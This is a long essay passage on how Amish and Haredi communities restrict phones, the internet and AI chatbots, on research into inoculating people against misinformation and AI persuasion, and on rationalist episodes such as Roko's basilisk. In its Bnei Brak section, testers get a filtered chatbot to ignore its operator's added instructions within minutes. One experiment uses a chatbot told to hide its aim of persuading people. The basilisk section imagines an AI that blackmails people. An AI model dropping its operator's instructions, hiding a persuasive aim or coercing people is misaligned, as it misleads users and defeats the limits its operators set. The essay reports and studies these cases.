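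Mobile phones raised the question again. Amish builders began using them in the early 1990s at sites that had no telephone line yet, and the phones might have spread quietly if they had not gained cameras, text messaging and, after 2007, fast internet access. In 2014, parents in Lancaster asked an Amish businessman to speak to their teenagers. The businessman, who had given up his own mobile phone, argued that people choose badly when they choose alone, and that an internet phone makes their choices private, so nobody else can help.

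Several districts adopted devices that make phone use visible again. Nolt visited churches in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania whose members had replaced their mobile phones with a box that carries calls to an old-fashioned cordless handset but has no texting or internet. The media scholar Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, describes a similar "black-box phone" from a settlement where about 100 building crews left for work each day. The phone plugs into a vehicle's cigarette lighter, and the whole crew shares it and can hear every call. Its makers deliberately made it awkward to carry.

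This is well targeted for a group rule, because it allows the calls a builder needs and excludes most of the private use that worried the ministers. But Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones although their church forbade them, and one of her closest contacts was a minister with a smartphone and a Facebook account. She interprets this as freedom to adapt within a continuing conversation about proper use. She may be right, but she relied partly on interviews with about 30 Amish leaders, who have some reason to describe rule-breaking in their churches kindly.

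Communities sometimes reject even modified devices. In 2005 Allen Hoover, a horse-and-buggy Mennonite, created a computer with no internet connection, sound or games for Plain people, a term for members of the Amish and similar churches. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people lined up to see it at a trade fair and that he sells about 400 a year. Some communities still banned it because it was too similar to an ordinary computer.

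### Approved phones and school places

In Haredi communities, rabbis issue rulings without a members' vote, and a ruling is followed mainly by the followers of the rabbis who signed it. In May 2012, some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis denounce the internet. In Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, the anthropologist Ayala Fader says the leaders originally wanted a total ban but soon saw that it was impossible. They settled for filters, and a market developed for "kosher" phones, which either filter the internet or have no browser.

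Haredi communities use school admission to enforce limits on internet use. In 2005 rabbis and school heads in Lakewood, New Jersey, a centre of Haredi study, announced that schools would not admit children from homes with internet access, with exceptions for parents who needed it for work. Haredi schools elsewhere have required parents to sign a declaration that they use a filter. Losing a school place is a powerful sanction partly because it punishes the child for what the parent owns, and because a school's reputation affects whom its pupils can marry.

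### Rulings on chatbots since 2023

The Skver movement, a Hasidic group based in the village of New Square, New York, banned AI in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Its rabbis wrote that AI was "open to all abominations, heresy, and infidelity without limits", according to the news agency JTA, and they forbade it in every form, "even by phone". A rabbi's secretary told the news site Shtetl that the matter concerned New Square alone. Sapir reports that 25 well-known Haredi rabbis signed a public ban on chatbots in June 2023 for much the same reasons.

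Those rulings treated chatbots as another form of unfiltered internet access. By 2026 rabbis were objecting to the conversation itself. The leaders of Gur, one of the largest Hasidic groups in Israel, forbade any "dialogue" with AI on any device, even for work, and extended the ban to AI customer service. Israel National News quotes their complaint that many people have found "a new, available and convenient friend" and become addicted to shallow conversation with something that isn't alive. Gur's members may still use tools that only produce an output, such as an image, under the supervision of the movement's technology centre.

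More than a dozen senior rabbis met in Lakewood on 4 January 2026 and planned a communal fast, followed by efforts to block AI texting services. One attendee told Keene that people who get used to chatbots agreeing with them will handle conflict at home badly. Another Haredi leader objected to AI-written commentary on the Torah, arguing that the labour of study is part of what makes it holy. This objection doesn't depend on whether the commentary is accurate. In *The Jewish Case Against AI*, Byron (2026) finds the rabbis' fear for the social fabric on the secular left as well.

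Rabbi Binyamin Chuta, a Haredi authority on religious law, worries more about accurate AI than inaccurate AI. In *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026), he says AI produces a lot of nonsense now but will improve. He objects that when people ask a chatbot about religious law, it lists every opinion and they pick the easiest, whereas a rabbi gives one ruling and expects them to obey it. In his view, then, the habit of consulting a chatbot would displace obedience to rabbis even if the chatbot never made a mistake.

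### How well the rules hold

The Lakewood rabbis were alarmed to discover that people could reach AI services by dialling a number, even from a phone with no internet connection. A rabbis' committee in Israel can block such numbers, but the United States has no equivalent, according to Israel National News' *Rabbis in Lakewood warn of AI addiction*. Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old Amish man whose church bans smartphones, also reached AI this way. When his employer asked him to research an excavating machine, he called 1-800-CHATGPT from his flip phone. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* takes the story from Erik German's 2026 New York Magazine report on the Amish of Holmes County, Ohio.

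Few Amish people seem to use AI so far. The historian Marcus Yoder estimates that fewer than half of the Holmes County Amish have internet access, and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. That would be fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000, though this is one observer's guess. The users German met were mostly in business. Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in metal fabrication, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail, according to Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*. His cousin John, 19, leaves the chatbot at work and spends his evenings with horses and chickens. The old separation of home from workplace appears to limit chatbots much as it limited telephones. The separation is incomplete, since another cousin, a minister, used ChatGPT for help with a Valentine's note to his wife.

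Haredi bans seem less effective, although the evidence is mostly testimony. David, 32, who lives in a very conservative community in Israel, told Spiriton that "everyone uses and consults ChatGPT". Chuta said that two of his own daughters use AI at work. Several of David's friends had removed their stricter filters altogether because the filters made AI useless for their jobs.

Spiriton's newsroom, Shomrim, also tested a public computer with a strict filter in the Haredi city of Bnei Brak. The filtering company adds its own instructions to the chatbot, but the testers got the chatbot to ignore them within a few minutes. It then described theologies without a supreme being, warned a tester posing as a student about the harms of conversion therapy, and encouraged him to enlist in the army. Journalists trying to defeat a filter are not typical users, though a curious teenager might be just as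 persistent.

### Why strict rules can strengthen a group

All these rules require members to give up money, convenience or both. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994) that such sacrifices help hold strict groups together. Members of a congregation provide one another with fellowship, worship and help in trouble, and each person benefits more when the others contribute more. Someone who enjoys the benefits but contributes little makes the group worse for everyone. Demanding requirements, such as wearing odd clothes or giving up cars, deter the half-committed. They also make outside pleasures harder to reach, so those who stay spend more of their time on the group.

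Suppose a church has 100 members, of whom 50 give ten hours a week and 50 give two. Each committed member values membership at the average contribution, which is six hours. The church then imposes a dress rule that is as burdensome as three hours' work. If the less committed members leave and the others still give ten hours, the average rises to ten. Each remaining member gains the equivalent of four hours and bears a burden of three, even though the clothes benefit no one. A rule as burdensome as five hours' work would leave even the committed members worse off. Iannaccone therefore expected both too little and too much strictness to harm churches. In American survey data, he found that members of stricter denominations attended more and gave more.

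In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested a related theory, that members prove their commitment to one another by accepting demanding requirements. They collected the rules of 83 nineteenth-century American communes, such as bans on alcohol, meat or contact with outsiders. Religious communes with more of these requirements lasted longer. In secular communes, the number of requirements made no difference, which counts against any theory that sacrifice alone produces loyalty. Longevity may itself partly explain the religious result, since a commune that survives for decades has more time to add rules and leaves more records of them.

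### How many young people stay

About 85% of Amish children eventually join the church, according to *The Amish* (Kraybill, Johnson-Weiner and Nolt, 2013). Stricter groups seem to keep more of their children. *An Amish Paradox* (Hurst and McConnell, 2010) reports that in Holmes County, the strict Andy Weaver group kept well over 90% and the more permissive New Order roughly 60%. In a Pew Research Center survey of Israel published in 2016, more than nine in ten adults raised as Haredim were still Haredi.

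These figures fit Iannaccone's model, but other explanations fit them too. Families choose their churches, and those that are already less committed may prefer a permissive one, which would lower its retention even if its rules had no effect. Members may also stay because leaving is hard. Amish teenagers can avoid shunning by leaving before baptism, so it can't be their main deterrent, but they would still leave with an eighth-grade education and lose everyday life with their families.

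Growth is even weaker evidence that a group's defences work. If an Amish couple raises six children and 85% stay, they add about five members to the next generation. If only 60% stayed, they would still add 3.6, nearly twice the number needed to replace the parents. Similarly, *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States* (Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde, 2001) found that higher and earlier fertility explained about three-quarters of conservative Protestant churches' gains on mainline ones.

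### What members pay

Much of the burden falls on children, who didn't choose it. Amish schooling ends after the eighth grade, which the United States Supreme Court allowed in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the court had not asked the children what they wanted. In 2019 a large Hasidic boys' school in Brooklyn gave more than 1,000 pupils the state tests in reading and mathematics, and all of them failed, as Eliza Shapiro and Brian Rosenthal reported in the New York Times in 2022. Spiriton writes that Haredi leaders in Israel try to withhold core secular subjects to keep people in the community.

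Adults make sacrifices too. The economist Eli Berman, in *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice* (2000), found that Haredi men in Israel studied full time until age 40 on average, even when their families were poor. He explained this, much as Iannaccone would, as a way to prove commitment to a community that looks after its members.

The case of Malki, 21, shows most clearly how hard dissent can be. She left an insular Hasidic community in Israel about a year before she spoke to Spiriton. She had been brought up to believe that the outside world was monstrous and had no normal people in it. She believed the same of the organisations that help people leave, and didn't dare contact them until a year after she had left. When her parents tried to marry her off quickly, she began asking a chatbot about work, about large families and about how to tell them she was leaving. From her community's point of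 view, AI had let in the kind of idea that displaces members or values. But she also got rid of a false belief that had kept her from people who could help, and it is hard to admire a defence that depends on such beliefs.

However, a chatbot is not always a better guide than a rabbi. In the Bnei Brak test, the chatbot told the supposed student that religious law was perfectly clear about his duty to enlist, but Orthodox rabbis disagree with one another about this.

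### Whether AI could seal a community off

Isolation has always taken a lot of work. Parents have to vet books and friends and find suitable teachers, and their children often grow up with poorer prospects. Some people who write about AI fear that it will remove these difficulties. AI could write thousands of engaging novels that suit a church's values, teach advanced calculus without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. If machines also did most paid work, young people would have less reason to deal with outsiders. An isolated community might then last for centuries, because many people would give up a principle such as "follow the evidence" before they gave up a belief central to who they are.

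Parts of this are already feasible. eJewishPhilanthropy's *As AI spreads, Jewish groups grapple with what it means* reports that Sefaria, a free online library of Jewish texts, used AI to translate a seventeenth-century Torah commentary in six months, with a rabbi checking every line. A person would have taken 18 months. The educational organisation Aish is using AI to turn thousands of hours of classes into a curriculum. Neither organisation wants to isolate anyone, but a closed school could use the same methods. Gur's exception for output-only tools would even allow a supervised office to produce pictures for schoolbooks without ordinary members ever talking to a machine.

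So far, though, chatbots have mostly made these communities more open. The Bnei Brak filter failed within minutes, and Malki used AI to leave. Haredim and Amish business owners adopt AI because they need to trade with outsiders, and that need won't disappear unless paid work does. Many Haredi leaders also reject the AI that would seal their communities off. If commentary on the Torah has to come from a Jew with a soul, an AI tutor can't replace a teacher, however reliably it follows instructions. Iannaccone's model suggests that a closed community with excellent novels and no money worries would ask so little of its members that the half-committed would have no reason to leave, and the group would lose some of the intensity that strictness gave it.

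These objections apply most strongly to chatbots that outside companies build and a filtering firm then tries to restrict. A community that trained its own model on approved texts and read every conversation might do much better, but it would need engineers with the education its schools withhold, or outsiders it was willing to trust.

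## The campaign to inoculate YouTube viewers against manipulation

Amish and Haredi rules protect members mainly by keeping outside influences away. In the early 1960s the American psychologist William McGuire proposed instead exposing people to hostile arguments weakened enough for them to defeat. He called this inoculation, after vaccines that use a weakened germ to prompt the body to make antibodies. Sixty years later, psychologists working with Google tried to inoculate YouTube's audience through advertisements.

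### From toothbrushing to manipulation techniques

McGuire started with beliefs that his students had probably never heard anyone attack, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He suspected that these beliefs were fragile because nobody had ever needed to defend them, just as a person raised in a germ-free room would be vulnerable to infection. Essays attacking the beliefs shook the students' confidence in them. Reading extra arguments for a belief beforehand gave students little protection, but they resisted much better if they had first read a few objections and answers to them.

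An inoculation therefore has three parts: a warning that someone will try to change your mind, a weakened version of their argument, and a refutation of it. The warning gives people a reason to prepare a defense, and the refutation helps them build it. Protection also seems to extend to arguments the inoculation didn't cover. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a proposal for teaching people about AI, cites a 2010 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) by Banas and Rains that confirmed this "umbrella protection".

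The method does not depend on whether the belief is true. A church could inoculate its children against sound arguments for leaving, and McGuire's results give no reason to think it would fail. Modern campaigns against misinformation avoid part of this problem by teaching people to recognise tricks of persuasion instead of defending particular beliefs. Many false claims use the same few tricks, so one lesson could also cover claims nobody has invented yet.

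### The videos and the field test

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five videos of about 90 seconds each. The videos covered emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (two options presented as the only ones), scapegoating and personal attacks. They warned viewers about each technique, explained what was wrong with it and gave harmless examples, including one from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The researchers kept politics out of the videos so that viewers would not start defending their own side.

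In six online experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or a video about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had a manipulative and a neutral version, and participants saw one of the two at random. The main measure was the gap between a participant's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts, so rating every post lower would not have improved the score.

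In the first five experiments, the videos improved the skill they taught, recognising the technique, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. The gains were generally smaller for judgements about which posts to trust (0.10 to 0.32) and smallest for what people said they would share (0.10 to 0.22), and some of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

For the field test, the team ran the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies as YouTube advertisements for American adults who had recently watched political or news content. The advertisements reached about 5.4 million people over 15 days, and 967,347 of them watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube offered a random 30% of these viewers one question each. Similar users who had not seen the videos got the same questions. A total of 22,632 people answered. For one question, respondents read the headline "Horrific TV show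 inspiring kids to do dangerous stunts across the country!" and chose whether it contained a command, emotional language, a false dichotomy or none of these.

The viewers did better than the comparison group by 0.09 on Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions. That is 4 or 5 more correct answers per hundred people if between a quarter and three-quarters of the comparison group answered correctly. The false-dichotomy video produced about 6 more and the emotional-language video about 2. The overall effect fell just short of 0.10, which the team had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. But a view cost only about five cents, so each additional correct answer cost little more than a dollar. If the gain applied to everyone who watched, roughly 40,000 people could name a trick they would otherwise have missed.

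Viewers only had to name a technique, and half of those who answered did so within 18.4 hours of watching. Some of the gain may come from learning vocabulary, since a person can see what is wrong with a false dichotomy without knowing the term. More importantly, all six test headlines contained a technique, so viewers who had come to see manipulation everywhere would have done very well.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

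Suppose a viewer sees ten manipulative headlines and ten honest ones, and flags those she thinks are manipulative. The table shows her results before training and two possible results afterwards, along with d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier.

| | Manipulative headlines flagged | Honest headlines flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.84 |
| After training, if she judges better | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1.37 |
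| After training, if she is only more suspicious | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.78 |

Both changes raise her score on manipulative headlines from 5 to 7, so the YouTube questions could not have told them apart.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argued that two inoculation games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, had made players more suspicious without making them better at telling true news from fake. In *Bad News*, the player spends about 15 minutes as a publisher of fake news, using six manipulative techniques to win followers. The researchers reanalysed data from five published papers. They measured the ability to tell true from fake as, in effect, the chance that a player rates a randomly chosen true item as more believable than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 50%.

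In one experiment with 96 players, this figure rose from 73% to 75%, which could easily be chance, while the players became clearly more inclined to call everything unreliable. In the largest dataset, from 13,564 players, discrimination improved from 88% to 91%, but the shift towards distrust was more than twice as large in standard units, and the test included only two true items. The title of the critics' paper therefore slightly overstates their results, though they were right that earlier studies had paid too little attention to true news.

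Four teams of students at the University of Victoria in Canada then repeated one of the *Bad News* experiments with more true items. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), 353 participants rated tweets before and after playing either *Bad News* or Tetris. Among *Bad News* players, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51. Some distrust was reasonable because three-quarters of the tweets were false, but the Tetris players saw the same mixture and became only slightly more distrustful.

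Extra distrust would do less harm if people usually believed too much. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people are already better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. This fits Mercier's view that people are, if anything, too hard to influence.

Supporters of inoculation replied by improving the games and reanalysing past experiments. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises with feedback. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) examined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without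 making them more suspicious in general.

Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden worked on both this meta-analysis and the YouTube study. In his newsletter post *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford praises their methods but points out that all the data come from the same extended research group. If the group's false headlines share some unrealistic giveaway, people could learn to spot that instead of misinformation, and all 33 experiments would have the same flaw.

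*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, an undated preprint based on 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reached the opposite conclusion. It reports that inoculation and media-literacy training made people readier to call items false but no better at telling true from false. Paying people did help them tell the two apart, which suggests that some of them already had the skill and had not bothered to use it.

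The choice of headlines can also make players appear to improve. An earlier study had found that *Bad News* helped Indian players tell true news from false, but it had used one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, recruited 150 Indians and reversed the order of the two sets for some of them. Overall, neither the participants' ability to tell true news from false nor their suspicion changed significantly. The later headlines in the original study may have been easier to judge, although 150 people are too few to rule out a small benefit from the game.

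The case for the videos is stronger than the case for the games because the laboratory tests of the videos included neutral posts from the start. But participants in those tests were asked to rate each post for manipulation, and people scrolling through a feed get no such prompt. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use the lesson unprompted and found that it had limited effect. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023), an earlier British experiment with 2,430 people, was more encouraging. On a simulated platform, inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation posts more than tagging the posts as false did, though less engagement with misinformation does not by itself show better judgement.

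### Fading and boosters

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,759 people for about a month in five experiments. In one experiment, participants read a misleading petition claiming that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. The petition lowered uninoculated participants' estimate of scientific agreement from 84% to 80%. Participants who had first read a warning and refutation raised their estimate from 85% to 92%.

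People who read the inoculating text had an advantage over the uninoculated group of 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. With a second dose of the same text after about a week, the advantage at 29 days was 0.48, but the difference between one dose and two could be due to chance. The effect of *Bad News* faded faster, from 0.78 immediately to 0.24 after nine days, when it was no longer statistically significant, and a booster game did not restore it. In that experiment the researchers measured how much people distrusted misleading posts, so part of what faded may have been general suspicion. The researchers report that the videos can remain effective for a month.

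How long the protection lasted depended mostly on how much of the lesson people remembered. In the climate experiment, the second dose improved their memory of the refutation but didn't change their motivation to resist. Being tested may help for the same reason. Lewandowsky and Yesilada (2021), in *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, cite an earlier experiment in which the benefit of a game was gone after two months, but lasted three months among people who took repeated tests. A single YouTube advertisement gives viewers no such practice, whereas the Amish review their rules twice a year.

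### Lessons prepared with AI

Language models could write a new inoculation whenever a new falsehood appears. *Beyond Belief* (2026) compared short model-written messages, each containing a warning, a weakened example and a refutation, with the warning alone. The subjects were also language models, so the experiment cannot show directly whether such messages protect people.

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used AI to work out what a lesson should contain. A model labelled the persuasive tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and two researchers grouped the labels into 48 strategies. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. The resulting briefing described the strategies and reminded readers that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false.

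That reminder also mattered when the researchers briefed AI models. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, became worse at separating true claims from false ones when briefed on the strategies without the reminder, because it grew more doubtful of true claims but not of false ones. With the reminder, it did better than with no briefing.

The benefit to people was small. When 749 American adults rated true claims and AI-written false ones on a seven-point scale, the full briefing widened the gap between the two by 0.23 points, which could be chance. On topics they called unfamiliar, the gain was 0.42 points, with a margin of error that almost reaches zero. Belief in true claims was nearly identical with and without the briefing, so this lesson does not seem to have made people more suspicious in general. But people seldom mentioned what they had learned, naming one of the strategies in only 4.1% of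 their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% among people who had received no briefing.

### Warnings about a persuasive chatbot

A warning can also be about the speaker. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a preprint, had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot that was trying to change their minds about housing or another political topic. Some first read a short notice that developers and others can instruct chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present evidence selectively. The notice reduced the chatbot's influence by 48%, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers pooled the results as raw points. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no measurable additional effect. A few sentences were enough to help, at least in the conversation that followed, although *From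 Diagnosis to Inoculation* argues that people need to experience AI's failures and not just read about them.

The content of the warning matters more than its prominence. In late July 2026, a week before a European Union rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves took effect, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot moved people who saw no label 12.6 points towards its side on a 100-point scale, and those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label 13.1 points (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*). Nearly everyone had realised anyway that they were talking to an AI. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim of persuading them, and moved only 6.3 points.

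Neither experiment shows that people resisted the arguments they should have. Orchinik and Rand note that their topics have reasonable arguments on both sides, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told their chatbot to rely on facts and evidence, so the warnings may have prevented some justified persuasion. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, which is reassuring, but people who trust AI in general can still dismiss a good argument from a particular chatbot. A fairer test would give the same warning before conversations with accurate and misleading chatbots and check whether it made only the misleading ones less persuasive.

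Jan Kulveit, writing about the idea of AI replacing humanity, hopes that awareness of a memetic process is at least a weak antibody against it. These results suggest that "weak" is about right. Knowing only that the speaker was an AI did not help people at all. Learning about manipulation techniques helped a little, but the benefit faded. Learning a particular speaker's purpose just before the conversation roughly halved the conversation's effect. However, the most effective warnings concerned a persuader with instructions that someone could disclose. When an idea spreads among friends who sincerely believe it, nobody has a hidden purpose to reveal, and there is much less evidence that awareness protects people.

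## The rationalist community and the removal of blind spots

Inoculation has people examine a bad argument before anyone tries to persuade them with it. In 2009 Phil Goetz, a contributor to LessWrong, argued that examining ideas can also weaken people's resistance to them. He was writing for the community now known as rationalists, whose members were trying to reason better than people usually do.

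Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded LessWrong that same year. Its users write about probability, bias and decision-making, and many of them try to live by their conclusions. In 2000 Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Within a few years it was warning that a machine more intelligent than people could kill them all, a problem few others worked on then. The way this small community handles strange arguments has had effects far outside it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in human-level AI, helped the laboratory DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

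### Goetz's argument

Goetz's *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009) begins with the writer A.J. Jacobs, who spent a year trying to obey every commandment in the Bible. Some of the rules, such as stoning adulterers or refusing fruit from a tree less than five years old, are now impossible, illegal or embarrassing to follow. Many Americans call the Bible the word of God, but few are troubled by this. Goetz infers that religious communities protect their members from their own religion by tacitly agreeing which parts nobody has to follow.

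Goetz builds on this to argue that every culture contains ideas that would do damage if people acted on them consistently, and that people who live with such an idea for generations develop blind spots that stop them from doing so. The blind spots aren't logical, and a convert acquires the idea without them. Someone who grew up with both may notice that they conflict, and if he drops the blind spot and keeps the idea, he becomes more consistent but behaves worse. Goetz concludes that correcting one false belief at a time doesn't guarantee an improvement at every step, though he isn't recommending ignorance.

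A later LessWrong post, *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* (2017), restates the danger in logical form. Reasoning convinces a person that P implies Q. If he already believes P, he now has to believe Q, even if P was a mistake. For example, P might be "every command in this book is binding" and Q might be "adulterers must die". But he could just as logically start from the belief that Q is wrong and give up P. Goetz's argument therefore works only if people hold on to their general principles more firmly than to their moral reactions to particular acts. That assumption fits some converts and philosophers better than it fits most people.

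### How good his examples are

Most of Goetz's evidence is anecdotal. Missionaries told him of new converts in remote places who refused to let women teach them, made everyone in the village confess to everyone else and expected God to cure their diseases. An aide to the Dalai Lama struggled with questions about what his belief that life is undesirable would imply in other settings. Goetz thinks the aide had never applied a belief outside the context where he learned it, but one person's difficulty is weak evidence for a theory about Buddhism. Nobody counted how many converts behaved as the missionaries described, and missionaries had little reason to retell ordinary cases.

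Goetz's only figures concern terrorism. He suggests that radical Islam arises when young Muslims learn at Western universities to follow beliefs to their logical conclusions. As evidence, he cites a 2005 New York Times article by Peter Bergen and Swati Pandey, which he takes to show that over half of 75 terrorists had gone to a Western college. But Bergen and Pandey reported that 53% of the attackers in the four best-documented attacks had attended college, in the West or elsewhere. Even Goetz's version would prove little, because anyone planning an attack in the West will choose people who can live there unnoticed. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog did find far more engineers among violent Islamists than chance would produce. But they attributed this partly to graduates' blocked careers, and the pattern was weakest in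 Saudi Arabia, where engineers found work easily.

A commenter offered a different explanation for zealous converts. Children don't choose the religion they grow up in, but converting as an adult is a radical step that usually requires some zeal already. If zeal leads people to convert, we don't need to assume that converts lack immunity. People who convert in order to marry could help test the two explanations, because they probably have less zeal than other converts but no more inherited blind spots. If Goetz is right, they should still take scripture unusually literally. The commenter's explanation is less convincing for villages that converted together, if the missionaries' stories about them are accurate.

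Americans long professed that all people are equal, but Goetz notes that enormous blind spots kept this belief from moving them to free slaves or let women vote. In his terms, those blind spots were antibodies, and the abolitionists who took equality literally were right even though they had lost their immunity. This example complicates his argument because it shows that the process he describes can produce moral progress as well as fanaticism, and someone in the middle of it may not be able to tell which they are heading for.

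### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted a thought experiment in which people one day build an AI to do as much good as possible. More people die with each day of delay, so the AI would want people in the past to have hurried. It can't reach back in time, but it could adopt a policy of punishing those who knew that it might exist and did too little to help. This policy gives a motive to help only to people who foresee it, so the threat applies only to those who have heard the argument. Users later called the idea a basilisk, after the mythical creature that killed anyone who saw it.

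Roko's premises were familiar to his readers. They thought a great deal depended on future AI, and they discussed decision theories in which agents who can predict each other act as if they had made a deal, without communicating. He reasoned from these respectable premises to a conclusion that most people would laugh at, which is close to what Goetz had warned about.

The argument has a gap, though, because punishing someone once the AI exists would use resources and couldn't change what that person had already done. The policy benefits the AI only if people's earlier choices depended on expecting punishment. If people ignore such threats, an AI that can predict their behavior gains nothing by threatening them. The page *Roko's basilisk* on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site, adds that the blackmail would require a lot of shared information and trust between the two sides, which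 doesn't appear to exist here.

Yudkowsky replied angrily. In the comment quoted in IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*, he called Roko an idiot and told him that thinking in detail about blackmail by a superintelligence was the only thing that could give it a motive to follow through. He then deleted the post. According to a LessWrong user in *Where can I read about the Roko's basilisk drama*, the deletion made people talk more, and Yudkowsky removed the whole discussion. He banned the topic for about five years, until 2015, under a policy against information hazards, or information that may do harm as it spreads.

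Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had not believed Roko's scenario. He was shocked that Roko, thinking he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had promptly published it. He was also thinking of similar scenarios. This position is consistent, but few readers could have guessed it from his original reply.

The ban made the idea famous. In the following months people called it "the Forbidden Post", and the name "Roko's basilisk" started trending on Google by late 2012, according to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong. Slate ran a story about it in 2014, and the web comic xkcd alluded to it that year. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd* remarked that Yudkowsky could hardly complain that people were learning about it from RationalWiki when he had censored it on LessWrong. The ban also covered rebuttals, so users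 had little chance to say what they thought. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post, gives the moderators much of the blame for the myth that the idea was influential in the community.

The known harm from the argument itself is small. The original exchange includes a report of one person at the Singularity Institute who had terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky controlled only one website, whereas an Amish district can keep out telephones because its members have promised to obey and can see one another's houses. He also deleted the objections along with the argument, which meant giving up McGuire's successful method of showing people an argument together with its refutation.

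### The group around Ziz LaSota

Ziz LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s, hoping to work on the dangers of AI, and attended rationalist workshops. Her blog attracted a small following, mostly young people with technical training. Outsiders call them Zizians, but they don't use the name, and they deny having a clear leader or even being a group. They are anarchists and vegans, and they believe that the two hemispheres of a brain can have different genders and conflicting interests.

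Some of their beliefs are stricter versions of common rationalist ones. Many rationalists think animal suffering matters a lot, and some avoid meat for that reason. LaSota wrote as if eating meat made ordinary people accomplices to mass murder. Decision theorists on LessWrong had argued that an agent who never gives in to threats will receive fewer of them, which is also the usual answer to the basilisk. LaSota's circle reportedly turned this into a rule of resisting coercion whatever the cost. But the theory works only if the other side can foresee the resistance, so following the rule with a stranger who has never heard of it brings on the fight it was meant to prevent.

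Other rationalists had broken with the group years before the 2025 killings. In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others, who had come in robes and masks to protest at a retreat in Sonoma County held by the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops. An anonymous website warned readers against the group's ideas and psychological exercises, and another warning, "A community alert about Ziz", circulated in early 2023. This exclusion probably protected most of the community. It may also have left LaSota's companions with only one another to talk to, whereas a shunned Amish member can confess and return.

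The Associated Press links six deaths to the group, including those of two members. *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, the agency's survey of the cases, ran in The Independent in February 2026, when none had gone to trial. The table adds later developments.

| Event | Who died | Whom prosecutors have charged | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the landlord Curtis Lind, California, 2022 | Emma Borhanian, a member | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Trial postponed several times; competency hearings for Dao, whose lawyer says Dao is not guilty (February 2026) |
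| Shooting at a house in Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Michelle Zajko, their daughter | Charged in June 2026; she has denied any part in it |
| Killing of Lind, California, January 2025 | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder | Awaiting trial (February 2026) |
| Shootout at a traffic stop, Vermont, 20 January 2025 | David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut, for Maland's death | Not guilty plea; possible death penalty; next hearing set for 23 November 2026 |

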